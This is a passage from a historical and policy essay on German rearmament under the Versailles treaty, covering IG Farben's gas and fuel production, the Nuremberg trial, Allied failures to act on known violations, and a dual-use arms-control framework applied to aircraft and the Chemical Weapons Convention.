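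Hebert put the company's share of this programme's planned capacity at over 75 per cent in September 1939 and an estimated 90 per cent by the end of 1942. He did not give tonnages for mustard gas, so it is hard to say when Germany first had a militarily useful supply.

LeFebure had claimed that dye works could make poison gas in bulk within forty days. The German programme of the 1930s took years, but this does not quite refute him, because the government was again building permanent, separate plants in peacetime, and gas production competed with gunpowder production for some ingredients.

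Nerve agents are a better test of his argument, because nobody had planned to make them. In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, an IG Farben chemist at Leverkusen, was looking for new insecticides when he found a compound, later called tabun, that was also extremely poisonous to people. German firms had to report discoveries of possible military value, so the company told the army. Army specialists saw a demonstration in 1937 and made the work secret, and Schrader moved to another laboratory to continue it. In 1938 his group found sarin, which was even more poisonous.

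LeFebure had predicted almost exactly this kind of discovery. Schrader really was working on insecticides, so no inspector reading his research plan in 1936 could have objected to it. But LeFebure was wrong in this case to think that an existing dye works could then produce the new weapon. Tabun was so dangerous to make that the army needed a specially designed factory. Construction began at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, early in 1940, and large-scale production started only in 1942, more than five years after the discovery. The factory made about 12,000 tons before the Germans abandoned it in early 1945.

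Germany never used tabun in battle. Hebert partly credited Otto Ambros, the IG Farben director who oversaw much of the company's work on gas and rubber, with dissuading Hitler from using poison gas.

### The Nuremberg case

American prosecutors charged 24 IG Farben executives in May 1947. The judges dropped one from the case because he was too ill, and tried the other 23. The most contested charge was that they had helped plan and wage aggressive war.

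The prosecution argued that the defendants had used IG Farben to further Hitler's plans, with Krauch as the main link to the government. It cited the 400,000 Reichsmarks the company gave in February 1933 to an election fund for Hitler and his allies, and the company's work on almost every important war material. It also quoted Krauch's report of April 1939, in which he wanted Germany and its allies to be a match for "practically the rest of the world". The prosecutors argued that men so closely involved in rearmament must have known its purpose.

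The tribunal held that rearmament was not a crime in itself, so the prosecution had to prove that each defendant knew Germany was arming for a planned war of aggression. None of the defendants had attended the secret meetings where Hitler disclosed his intentions. Keitel had opposed Krauch's appointment because a man from industry might learn how many divisions the army was forming.

The judges also thought the company had not behaved as if it expected war. It was building a dye works near Manchester with the British firm Imperial Chemical Industries until the last days of August 1939. Fritz ter Meer, its leading technical director, was planning a trip to America that autumn for tests of buna tyres. Krauch's plans had target dates as late as 1943. These facts are fair evidence that the directors did not know about the attack on Poland, but weaker evidence that they expected lasting peace,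 because a company can invest abroad while its government prepares for a war some years away.

The tribunal acquitted all 23 defendants on the aggressive war charges. Hebert agreed with obvious reluctance. In a passage reproduced by the Mazal Library, he found that they had taken part in rearmament with "reckless disregard of the consequences". He also found the circumstances strongly suspicious, but did not think the evidence met the high standard of proof that earlier trials had set.

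The court convicted thirteen of the men on other charges. Legal Tools, a database of international criminal law, lists nine convictions for plundering property in occupied countries and five for slave labour, with ter Meer convicted of both. The sentences ran from one and a half to eight years, according to TU Freiberg's *The Corporation on Trial*.

The acquittals are a poor measure of how much the company contributed to rearmament. The majority accepted that the defendants had knowingly strengthened Germany's war potential through fuel, rubber, nitrogen and light metals. It was less sure about explosives, where it thought the state had clearly taken the initiative, but it accepted that IG Farben had supplied experts and capital. The defence also argued that the largest producer, Dynamit AG, was independent of IG Farben. Hebert argued more convincingly that it was not, because IG Farben owned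 60.5 per cent of its shares and had to give approval before it could build new plants. A defence witness from Dynamit AG had himself calculated that IG Farben's subsidiaries made 92 per cent of Germany's explosives from 1930 to 1944.

Historians have since been more interested in the company's motives. Peter Hayes, in *Industry and Ideology* (1987), argues that IG Farben's managers adapted to the government's demands one step at a time rather than shaping Nazi policy. Each step made commercial sense to men who saw their duty in narrow professional terms. Hayes considers this a serious moral failure, but not a conspiracy for war. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), puts more weight on partnership. He stresses that German business gained high profits and a tightly controlled workforce from the regime, and that IG Farben's expensive bet on synthetic fuel suited Hitler's wish to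 be independent of imports.

The two historians differ more in emphasis than on the facts. The fuel contract fits both accounts, since the company wanted rescue from its losses and the government wanted petrol. Göring also used some compulsion, threatening in December 1936 to seize firms that did not cooperate with the Four Year Plan. But he seldom needed to carry out such threats against IG Farben, which had skills the state could not have found elsewhere in Germany.

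### Which products converted quickly?

| Product | Civilian starting point | State order or contract | Useful output | Later scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol at Leuna | A plant making 100,000 tons a year | December 1933 | About 300,000 tons a year by 1934 or 1935 | 600,000 tons a year at its peak |
| Magnesium | 600 tons a year | 1933 | 1934 | Capacity of 17,100 tons a year in 1939 |
| Gunpowder and explosives | Ample ammonia, but few explosives plants | 1934 | A large stock by 1939, with some output earlier | 5,000 tons of gunpowder used a month in 1941 |
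| Petrol from new plants | The process used at Leuna | 1934 and 1936 | From 1936, but too little for a long war in 1939 | 3.4 million tons in 1943, including Leuna |
| Synthetic rubber | A small-scale process | 1935 | 1940 | 117,000 tons in 1943 |
| Mustard gas | Chlorine and intermediates | 1935 | Programme still incomplete in 1939 | Full target due in mid-1942 |
| Tabun | Insecticide research | Army interest from 1937 | 1942 | About 12,000 tons by 1945 |

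Conversion was fastest where a factory already made the same product for civilians and lacked only a buyer, as with Leuna's petrol and the nitrogen in exported fertiliser. Where Germany had the process but not the factories, as with rubber and most of its fuel, it had to build for four to six years before output could support a war. The magnesium plant at Aken was quicker, probably because the air force arranged the money at the start and IG Farben already made the metal at Bitterfeld. The second plant, at Stassfurt, still took four years.

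Money and state orders explain most of the growth after 1933, as they do for aircraft. But the inherited chemical industry was probably harder to replace than the aircraft industry, because Germany could not easily have bought a nitrogen industry abroad the way it could have bought an aircraft licence. Even with BASF's help, France had needed about five years just to set up a company to run its own nitrogen works. Without plants like Oppau and Leuna, Germany would have had to spend several years building them or stockpile imported nitrates before it could risk another blockade.

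When Allied aircraft bombed the German fuel works in 1944, they also cut the supply of explosives. *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical* (2012), which draws on the American bombing survey, calls this effect fortuitous because the plants that made ammonia and methanol for explosives had not been priority targets, but stood alongside the fuel units and depended on them.

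## What did other governments know, and why did they not act?

Other governments learned of most of Germany's treaty violations within a few years, and newspapers reported some of them. Inspectors, spies or leaks from officials can reveal a violation, but responding to it requires agreement on how serious it is and a penalty that someone is willing to impose. After 1926, the former Allies seldom had either.

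### The exposures of 1926 and 1927

In early December 1926, the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the Reichswehr was getting munitions from the Soviet Union. On 9 December, the Social Democratic newspaper *Vorwärts* ran the story under the headline "Soviet Grenades for German Guns", according to Far Outliers (2024), a blog that quotes a history of the period. Dockers at Stettin had seen freighters bringing in the shells and admitted they had taken extra pay to keep quiet.

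On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann told the Reichstag about the army's cooperation with the Soviets and, as The Weimar Republic's *December 1926* records, its evasion of the 100,000-man limit. He had opposed the Allies' terms in 1919, resigning as head of government rather than accept the Versailles treaty. Deputies shouted "knave" and "traitor", according to *Crisis in Reichstag*, a press report of the debate, and the Nationalists walked out. The chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, declined to answer the speech because it dealt with past events. The Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926) reported that his government lost a vote of confidence the next day and resigned.

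Observers expected the scandal to end the secret programmes. One newspaper report, *German Political Crisis*, called it generally recognised that secret arming "must in future fail". But Lipetsk stayed open for more than six years afterwards. The Allies did not change course either. On 11 December, two days after the *Vorwärts* headline, they had announced that their last control commission would leave Germany at the end of January, and it left on schedule.

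The Lohmann affair, which exposed the navy's secret businesses, followed in August 1927. Kurt Wenkel, a business journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, wondered how the navy's failing film company had survived, and traced its support to secret funds run by Captain Walter Lohmann. The government blamed Lohmann alone and threatened prosecutions for treason. The Reichstag later voted 26 million Reichsmarks to settle the losses. The government then continued the secret programme under confidential audit, so the exposure probably improved its management.

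In a 1929 article in the magazine *Die Weltbühne*, Walter Kreiser described military work hidden in German aviation. A court sentenced him and its editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to eighteen months in prison for betraying military secrets. The verdict more or less confirmed the article for any foreign government that still doubted it.

### Why inspection ended

The inspectors' work nearly stopped in 1923, when Germany refused to deal with French and Belgian officers during the occupation of the Ruhr. When a general inspection began in September 1924, they made almost 800 visits in six weeks, according to Burns and Urquidi. They found that most of the violations the Allies had listed in 1922 remained, along with many new ones.

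The Allies could still penalize Germany by keeping troops there. In January 1925 they refused to withdraw from the zone around Cologne on schedule. That October Krupp began to demolish its great gun works, and the last troops left the zone in January 1926. Better relations after Locarno also helped, but delaying the withdrawal gave Germany a clear reason to comply.

During 1926 the British became impatient to finish the commission's work. In November Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, told Parliament that "a certain number of points" were still outstanding (Hansard 1926). France wanted permanent inspection in the Rhineland but gave way when Germany and Britain objected. The commission closed on 31 January 1927 with a dispute over Germany's eastern fortifications unsettled. The Allies had wanted 88 of them demolished but settled for 28 the day after the commission closed.

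In theory the League of Nations now took over under Article 213, but it never opened an investigation. The work fell to military attachés at the embassies, to spies, and to Marshal Foch's committee at Versailles, which combed German newspapers and trade catalogues. The committee noticed that seaplanes had taken part in naval manoeuvres in September 1928, and that the aircraft maker Rohrbach was openly advertising warplanes to be built in Copenhagen. Foch complained about both to the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body that supervised the treaty. The British member refused to join a protest over the seaplanes, arguing that only the League now had authority. The conference dissolved in 1931.

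Burns and Urquidi conclude that the attachés were about as good at finding violations as the inspectors had been, and that Germany did not increase its violations after 1927. They base the second conclusion partly on Berenice Carroll's study of the army's mobilisation plans. That conclusion fits the army better than aviation, since the Reichswehr expanded its secret flying courses and the weapons tests at Lipetsk in 1928.

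The British army was perceptive in its reports from these years. In January 1930 General Milne, its chief of staff, described eight kinds of treaty violation. His evidence included a Reichswehr telephone directory that listed a "Generalstab", or general staff, which the treaty had abolished. He judged that the German army was no menace to peace, but that its leaders were preparing for a large expansion "at some future date". He also warned that the chemical industry could convert quickly to war production.

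Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the attaché in Berlin, reached a similar view two years later. He had seen dummy anti-tank guns with wooden barrels on real steel carriages with sights, and reckoned that the army could fit real barrels in a few hours. Both officers distinguished Germany's actual strength from its latent military capacity. But Marshall-Cornwall thought that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions", and he doubted that Britain could go on suppressing German power by threatening superior force.

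### The airliner problem at Geneva

The League opened a general disarmament conference at Geneva in February 1932. The conference's air commission soon agreed that governments could not safely limit or abolish their air forces unless something stopped them from using airliners in war. A country that scrapped its bombers would be exposed to any neighbour with a large airline. In 1919 the Allies had faced this problem only with Germany, but it now applied to every country, and Germany had the leading airline network in Europe.

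The French delegation's plan appeared in April 1932 in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). Under the plan, national owners could keep only small aircraft. The French suggested a limit on empty weight but left the figure blank, and conceded that they might also need a limit on engine power. International Air Transport Unions would own all larger aircraft, with a single union for all of Europe. International companies would fly the routes, with directors and pilots drawn from the member countries. The League could requisition the aircraft for use against an aggressor, and members would promise not to seize them.

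This plan improved on the 1922 definitions by allowing airliners to be as large and fast as airlines wanted. But the aircraft would still have been kept overnight on national airfields, and a government about to start a war was unlikely to have kept a promise not to take them. The unions would also have divided orders for new aircraft according to each country's industrial capacity, so Junkers could have gone on developing large aircraft at Dessau, with foreign customers helping to pay. The plan would have been more useful for inspection, since a Belgian or Dutch director had a good chance of noticing if German pilots began leaving for bombing courses.

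The British came to the idea later. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister and former prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". According to *world police for world peace* (2009), he saw no defence except to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed Britain's. He spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing all air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

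Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, argued for this at Geneva in February 1933. *Regulation of Aviation*, a press report, says the American delegate Hugh Gibson replied that geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable in the United States. The conference set up a committee of eighteen powers under the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga. *Air Control Plans*, another press report, says the committee's main task was to find out whether governments could agree on effective control and apply it universally.

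The word "universally" meant that one large country's refusal could block the scheme. But the French had allowed for separate regional unions, so Europe could have gone ahead without the United States. The disagreements among Europeans were harder to overcome. German delegates wanted other countries to give up their air forces but did not want to hand over Lufthansa. Britain's draft treaty of March 1933 reserved the right to bomb "for police purposes" in remote regions, which in practice meant bombing rebels in its empire. France would not give up its bombers until control of civil aviation was in place, and other governments had little reason to surrender their airlines before they knew the bombers would go.

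Airminded's *ban the airship* (2010) attributes the collapse of the Geneva disarmament conference to each delegation guarding its own national interest. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference faded away the next year. In June 1935 a member of Parliament asked Eden to have it recalled to discuss the plans for civil aviation. Eden replied that this would serve no useful purpose until the main powers reached an understanding (Hansard, 1935). The idea of international control of aviation outlasted the conference, and *'Aviation Will Either Destroy or Save Our Civilization'* (Zaidi, 2011) covers proposals for it from 1920 to 1945.

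### The Knauss memorandum

In May 1933, while diplomats at Geneva were still discussing how to keep airlines out of war, the Lufthansa director Robert Knauss sent Milch a plan for a bomber fleet. Knauss assumed that Germany meant to become a great power again and would have to be able to fight France and Poland at once. He expected the dangerous period to be the early stage of rearmament, when Germany was still too weak to defend itself. Hitler had told his generals in February that France would attack during this period if it had any real statesmen.

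Knauss wanted to shorten the period of danger by secretly building about 390 four-engined bombers, each able to carry 2,000 kg of explosive, incendiary or gas bombs. France and Poland would then hesitate to attack because their cities would be at risk. Weapons and Warfare calls this a "risk Luftwaffe", after the German navy's theory before 1914 that even a fleet unable to defeat Britain could deter it by making war too risky. Knauss thought that five new army divisions or two new pocket battleships would barely change the balance of power, and that the money for the two ships would buy about 400 bombers. He also believed that Germany could quietly prepare the crews and equipment through Lufthansa and the army's flying units, then combine them very quickly.

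Knauss's cost estimates look optimistic. A pocket battleship cost roughly 80 to 90 million Reichsmarks. At the average price in the Reichswehr's 1932 programme, which was mostly for small aircraft, 390 aircraft would have cost 286 million. Knauss also said nothing about finding enough trained men, a surprising omission for an airline manager.

Milch agreed with the memorandum and passed it to Göring. *Airpower in 20th Century* reports, however, that in August the defence minister, Blomberg, said he wanted an air force that could also work with the army and navy, rather than a "strategic air force" of this kind. Germany never built Knauss's fleet, but the 1933 programme did favour bombers, which its planners hoped would deter an attack. Britain reacted most strongly, although the memorandum had not mentioned it and the early bombers could not seriously threaten it.

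### Counting the Luftwaffe

*British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1966), a master's thesis based on published documents, is the main guide to the early British figures. The British Air Ministry mainly counted aircraft organised into squadrons. The Foreign Office was more alarmed, partly because its permanent head, Sir Robert Vansittart, had his own informant inside the German air ministry. Vansittart passed information to Winston Churchill, who was out of office and campaigning for rearmament.

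Some Germans hardly tried to hide the programme. In June 1933 an air ministry official named Bolle told the British air attaché that secrecy was useless and that the Arado company had only ever built powerful single-seaters. Bolle took this back after Britain protested. The attaché suspected that the German government had arranged the conversation to see how Britain would react to open rearmament.

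At first the public argument was largely about airliners. Early in 1934 the Air Ministry thought that Germany could use about 250 civil aircraft in war. Captain Guest, a member of Parliament, claimed 1,099 in March and 1,800 in July. Lord Rothermere's newspapers put the number at about 2,400, more than all the civil aircraft Germany had licensed. British officials also estimated that Germany had at least 3,000 trained pilots and 10,000 or more glider pilots whom it could soon train for war. Few of the glider pilots can have been close to ready, since the gliding tests required so little flying. Interest in convertible airliners had faded by early 1935, as military and civil designs grew further apart.

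| Subject | Estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly output, early 1934 | 60 (Air Ministry) | 31 on average in 1933, 164 in 1934 |
| Monthly output possible in wartime | 2,500 (French general staff) | About 690 achieved in 1939 |
| Military aircraft, November 1934 | 600 to 1,000 (Baldwin); 1,100 (French government) | About 565 to 600 fit for front-line squadrons |
| Future front-line strength, forecast in mid-1934 | 1,440 by 1942 (Air Ministry) | 2,847 in August 1938 |
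| Future front-line strength, forecast in autumn 1934 | 1,300 by autumn 1936, and 1,500 to 1,600 eventually (Air Ministry) | 3,609 in September 1939 |

The figure of 565 aircraft comes from Purves, who dates it to the end of 1935, but it fits the end of 1934 much better, because Germany built more than 3,000 aircraft in 1935. Many of the 565 lacked engines or other parts, and squadrons had only six or seven aircraft each. The French figure of 2,500 aircraft a month was based on what German factories had built in the First World War, when aircraft were far simpler.

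The Air Ministry's estimate for 1934 was therefore only slightly high, but its forecasts were much too low. The first was much like Britain's own plan to expand the Royal Air Force from 844 front-line aircraft to 1,304 in five years. The ministry seems to have expected Germany to build at a British pace. Sir Edward Ellington, the chief of the air staff, thought that Germany might be able to keep 2,000 aircraft in action within about five years. Officials considered this estimate "unduly alarming" and did not send it to the Cabinet, although it was more accurate than the ministry's own forecasts.

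In November 1934 Baldwin assured Parliament that Germany had less than half of Britain's air strength in Europe, and that Britain would still be 50 per cent stronger a year later. Churchill expected Germany to match Britain by then. In March 1935 Hitler told British ministers that he already had as many aircraft as Britain. Hitler was exaggerating, but in May Baldwin admitted to Parliament that his forecast had been completely wrong. His figure for 1934, though, had been much more accurate than most of his critics' figures.

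Hitler now gained more from boasting than from secrecy, and foreign estimates began to err more by overstating German air strength than by understating it. In September 1938 the British ambassador in Paris reported that the French foreign minister was badly shaken by what the American flyer Charles Lindbergh had said after visiting Germany. Lindbergh had reportedly put German strength at 8,000 aircraft and possible output at 1,500 a month. The first figure could be close only if it included trainers, and the second was more than three times actual output that year. *The Production of Military Aeroplanes* (1939), an article in an engineering journal, described current estimates as ranging from extremely cautious to "fantastic and even ridiculous".

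### Why they did not act

Britain's handling of a French dossier in 1933 is the clearest case of a government that knew about German rearmament and did not act. France compiled its evidence that summer and sent it to London for comment on 4 August, but the Foreign Office did not reply. The French ambassador asked again in September, and the French premier, Édouard Daladier, then raised it with Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary.

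In November Simon explained that examining the evidence might embarrass the disarmament talks, which Germany had just left. By then, as Burns and Urquidi recount, the War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of the dossier. In December Simon gave another reason, that Britain could not use its own evidence in public because it came from secret sources. This was a disadvantage of replacing inspectors with spies, since a control commission could have published its findings. When France prepared to go to the League alone, the Foreign Office warned in January 1934 of "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France apparently dropped the matter.

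Cost does not explain this decision, because checking a dossier was nearly free, but it does help to explain why nobody used force. The Depression had cut government revenue, and Britain did not begin to expand its air force until 1934. France had occupied the Ruhr in 1923 without British support, at great expense, and did not want to act alone again. When the last Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, the Allies also gave up their cheapest penalty for a violation, which was to prolong the occupation.

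Doubts about the treaty's fairness probably mattered more in London. Many British officials thought it unreasonable to keep Germany disarmed for ever while its neighbours kept large forces. Marshall-Cornwall wrote that most Britons, if they were Germans, would join the Stahlhelm, a nationalist veterans' league that gave its members military training. The British government hoped to replace the disarmament clauses with a new agreement that Germany would accept, so it saw each violation as something to legalise later. In the spring of 1934 the Foreign Office acknowledged that it had been "inclined to ignore" the violations for this reason.

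The division between Britain and France made both of their policies worse. Burns and Urquidi think that either British accommodation or French compulsion might have worked if the Allies had applied it consistently. Their argument is more persuasive for compulsion, at least in 1933, when Germany had no air force ready to fight and only enough ammunition for about fourteen days of war with Poland. Accommodation depended on Hitler wanting a limited force, and his later programmes suggest that he did not.

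French overestimates of German strength also made forcing Germany to comply look more dangerous than it was. In February 1934 Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 men with military training, a figure that apparently included the Nazi party's part-time formations. The German army had about 170,000 men that summer.

Fear of bombing explains little of the inaction in 1933, because the Luftwaffe barely existed, though that fear did make the British keener to save the Geneva talks. It mattered more in September 1938, when Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany take the Czech borderlands. *The German Air Force* (1939) reported that claims of German air superiority had helped to form opinion at the time. British planners had been working with a forecast of 600,000 deaths from sixty days of bombing, but German air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in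 the whole war. Felmy's later complaints suggest that, at the time of Munich, the Luftwaffe was in no condition to carry out the attack the British feared.

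## When can a technology's military use be limited without its civil use?

The main naval powers agreed in Washington in February 1922 to limit their battleships, two months before the Allies issued their definitions of a military aircraft. They appointed no inspectors and put no cap on merchant shipping. They could rely on their own intelligence services because a battleship had heavy armour and very large guns, and shipyards built it by different methods from a freighter. Observers could not so easily tell a poison gas plant from a dye plant, and they could not always tell a bomber from an airliner.

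*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains such contrasts by two properties of the technologies. It argues that technology makes some agreements much harder to design than others, though not that it decides everything.

### Detection and disclosure

A government that accepts a limit on its weapons wants to know that its rivals are keeping to theirs, and it has to give them information in return. It has a detection problem if it gets too little information to notice a rival cheating, and a disclosure problem if it gives so much that a rival may learn where its forces are weak.

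Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civil use, determines how hard detection is. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes. The first is physical properties that an observer can see or measure, such as a warship's armour. The second is the development process, since some weapons come off the same production lines as civil goods while others need their own. The third is doctrine and deployment, or how people use the finished product. By the 1970s, for example, the superpowers launched spacecraft from well-known open sites but kept many of their missiles in underground silos. The fourth is the speed of conversion from civil to military use, because a slower conversion gives other governments longer to notice.

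Integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, determines how much inspectors would learn beyond what they came to check. It is higher when the technology does many jobs and each further use is cheap. An inspector checking a factory for armed drones may also find weak points in unarmed military drones, learn how many drones the country could build in a war, and see trade secrets. Inspecting a nuclear reactor reveals much less about other weapons or industries, because nuclear plants are separate from them.

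Combining the two properties gives four groups:

| Military and civil versions | Use | Expected result | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Best prospects for agreement | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970; early satellites |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection or a narrow ban | 6 | Nuclear technology; chemicals |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreement possible if governments rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors | 16 | Warships; aircraft |
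| Hard to tell apart | Wide | A "dead zone" where agreement nearly always fails | 5 | Cyber weapons; recent drones; modern biotechnology |

The episodes come from 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Some technologies changed enough to count more than once.

Rockets provide some of the best evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into silos, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections. Better spy satellites helped, but American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 and still had not been able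 to distinguish the space programme from the missile force.

Military and civil uses of satellites became harder to separate. Armies and companies both came to depend on satellites for many tasks. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The scores depend heavily on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe published their scoring rules, but they rated each property only as high or low, and they knew how the negotiations had ended when they assigned the scores. The most favourable group contains two episodes and the least favourable contains five, so changing a few scores would noticeably change the results.

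### What the German case can test

Vaynman and Volpe are wary of drawing conclusions from the Treaty of Versailles. A defeated country has to accept whatever inspection the victors demand, so its consent is weak evidence of what equals would accept. They count the ban on German airships, for instance, as neither supporting nor contradicting their theory.

The German case can still be used to test the part about detection. The Allies used force to overcome German objections to disclosure, at least on paper, but their inspectors still had to separate military from civil work. Vaynman and Volpe, drawing on the historian Richard Shuster, describe how hard this was in engineering. Inspectors had about 7,000 factories to check, and many could make both arms and ordinary goods. Their orders were to distinguish general machinery from machinery "especially intended" for war material, such as lathes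 for gun barrels. In practice many machines could do both jobs, and the firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under the guise of railway work. The Allies left much of the machinery in place, so inspectors had to keep returning without warning.

### Aircraft

Vaynman and Volpe score powered fixed-wing aircraft as widely used in both military and civil life, with military and civil versions easy to tell apart throughout 1903–2020. They argue that combat aircraft have no civil counterpart and that air forces and airlines have shared designs mainly for transport. In the 1920s, they write, airlines came to favour larger aircraft that could fly farther and carry more, while military designers had put power and agility first.

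This fits fighters well. No German airline had a use for a fast single-seater with machine guns, so the Reichswehr could not pass its fighters off as civil aircraft and flew them at Lipetsk instead.

Bombers fit much less well, because longer range and heavier loads made airliners more like them. Applying the four attributes to German bombers between 1919 and about 1935 gives a mixed result:

| Attribute | How a bomber compared with an airliner | Easy to distinguish? |
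|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Often a similar airframe and engines; bomb racks and gun positions visible at close range | Only on inspection |
| Development process | Same design offices and factories; the G 24 and Ju 52 each had both versions | No |
| Doctrine and deployment | Crews had to practise bombing and gunnery | Yes, if observers could watch the training |
| Speed of conversion | Fast for a single aircraft, slow for a trained force | Partly |

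Groves's 24-hour estimate for the Gotha covered the aircraft but not the crew.

Military transports were even harder to tell apart from civil ones. Vaynman and Volpe accept that air forces and airlines share basic transport designs, but say that the military and civil versions usually differ a good deal. The Luftwaffe, like Lufthansa, wanted transports to carry people and freight, and the Ju 52 needed far less change for that than for bombing.

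The score for aircraft fits the German record better from about 1935, as military and civil designs became less alike. Bombers seem to have gone from hard to fairly easy to distinguish from civil aircraft, and rockets later changed in the same way. Vaynman and Volpe divided rockets into two periods and could have done the same for aircraft.

That change would help the theory. If bombers before 1935 were hard to distinguish from civil aircraft, and aircraft were widely used in civil life, the theory predicts that attempts to limit bombers would fail. The Geneva disarmament conference did fail, partly because governments could not agree on what to do about airliners. The conference is not a clean test, however, because Germany walked out and the other governments disagreed about much else. Civil aviation was also still small, so aircraft may not yet have counted as widely used in civil life.

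A larger difficulty is that the theory covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not factories or machine tools as separate categories. Vaynman and Volpe had good reason to leave these out, because governments have hardly ever tried to limit general industrial equipment, and counting every such case as a failed agreement would have made the theory look stronger than it is. They do consider production when it bears on a particular weapon. But a score for aircraft leaves out design teams and managers, the most useful resource Germany gained from civil aviation.

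### Chemicals and explosives

The German record fits the score for chemicals better. Vaynman and Volpe rate the military and civil uses of chemicals as hard to distinguish on all four attributes. The nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both clear, odourless liquids. Many plants can also switch between products, as the German dye works did in the First World War. Chemicals score low for military integration because armies have mostly left gas to special units with a narrow task, and high for civil integration because civil chemistry supplies almost every industry.

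The phosgene tank that burst at Hamburg in 1928 illustrates the detection problem, because even after the accident it was unclear whether the gas was legal.

But military chemical products became easier to distinguish from civilian ones as they came closer to being weapons. Ammonia could be used to make fertilizer or explosives, whereas a shell-filling depot or the tabun factory had only a military use. This may explain why Vaynman and Volpe score explosives as easy to distinguish, since they have in mind finished weapons such as grenades, mines and warheads. They would probably have scored nitric acid as hard to distinguish.

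The stage of production that a limit covers can matter as much as the technology. The Allies closed arms factories, which inspectors could recognise, but spared ammonia plants, and so left Germany the stages of production that were hardest to replace.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The strongest evidence against pessimism is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons completely, yet the civil chemical industry has flourished, with annual output that Vaynman and Volpe put at $3–4 trillion. LeFebure had argued in 1921 that inspectors could not monitor such an industry.

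The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon mainly by its purpose. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Article 171 of the Versailles treaty also depended on purpose, but the quantity test makes the newer rule much easier to apply. If a company held a thousand tons of phosgene and had customers for only ten, inspectors could ask for an explanation without first proving what its directors intended.

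The convention also bans military preparations to use chemical weapons, which may include planning and training. A government therefore cannot lawfully keep gas troops ready and wait until a crisis to make the gas. This matters because preparing the troops can take longer than making the gas, as the German army found in 1915.

Inspectors use three lists, called schedules, to decide which chemicals need the closest attention. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as mustard gas and sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some commercial uses but could also go into weapons, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities, including phosgene. Chlorine is on none of the lists, but a government that filled bombs with it would still violate the treaty under its general definition of a chemical weapon.

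Every year governments must declare what their plants have made and what they expect to make. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, reports on the past year are due within 90 days of its end. Plans for the coming year are due at least 90 days before it begins for Schedule 1 chemicals, and at least 60 days before for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. By the end of 2024, the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had received declarations of relevant facilities or activities for 2023 from 88 states, 68 of them on time (OPCW, 2025).

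Inspectors then visit a sample of plants to check the declarations. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, reports that they met their target of 200 industry inspections in 2024 and carried out their 500th in China. National laws support these inspections. British companies and universities that work with certain toxic chemicals must supply information and admit inspectors, according to the UK government. In India, obstructing an inspection is an offence, and the country's National Authority for the CWC recorded 383 industry inspections up to June 2024.

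The rules also limit what inspectors can learn. Under "managed access", inspectors can enter a site, but their hosts may cover sensitive equipment and lock documents in a safe. In India, officials escort the inspectors, and their duties include protecting the plant's confidential information, according to a guide from the country's National Authority for the CWC. So an inspector can take a sample to check for a banned chemical without learning the whole manufacturing process.

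Vaynman and Volpe find two main reasons why chemical companies accepted inspections. By the 1990s their technology was mature, so inspectors could learn few secrets of value to a competitor. The companies were also used to visits from domestic regulators, and they helped write procedures that protected commercial information. Biotechnology companies had newer and more valuable research to protect and strongly opposed inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no inspection system.

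The German dye makers of 1919 feared inspectors from rival firms, which made them in some ways closer to the biotechnology companies. A modern inspection system would probably have met fierce resistance in the 1920s, even if someone had known how to design one.

One weakness of the theory is that it gives chemicals and modern biotechnology the same scores, though only chemicals have a working inspectorate. In both fields, military use is narrow, civil use is wide, and the two are hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe say the result depends on whether governments worry more about military secrets or commercial ones, which they determine by studying the negotiations. Their explanation is convincing, but a diplomat in 1980 could not have predicted the two outcomes from the scores.

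Not every violation of the convention has been caught or stopped promptly, either. OPCW's *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) describes 11 years of gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. Inspectors got a new chance to resolve them only when the Assad government fell. Former experts of that government then disclosed a site with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). The inspectors had known for years that Syria's account was incomplete, but knowing this was not enough to resolve the matter, as it had not been for the British officials who read the French dossier in 1933.

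One clear advantage of the convention's inspectorate over the control commissions is that it has no closing date. Governments declared 97 former weapons plants, according to the United Nations, and by the end of 2018 they had destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. Inspectors have continued to visit former plants. The Allies had no comparable arrangement for German factories after January 1927.

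### Where AI falls

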